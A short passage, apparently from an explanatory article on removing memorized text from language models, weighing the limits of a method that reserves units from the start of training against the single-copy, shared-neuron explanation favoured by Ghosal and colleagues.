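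This approach doesn't help with an existing model, because the reserved units have to be there from the start of training. It also doesn't show that ordinary models store duplicates. Text would also be hard to remove if a single copy were stored in neurons that the model needs for other things, which is the explanation Ghosal and colleagues favour.
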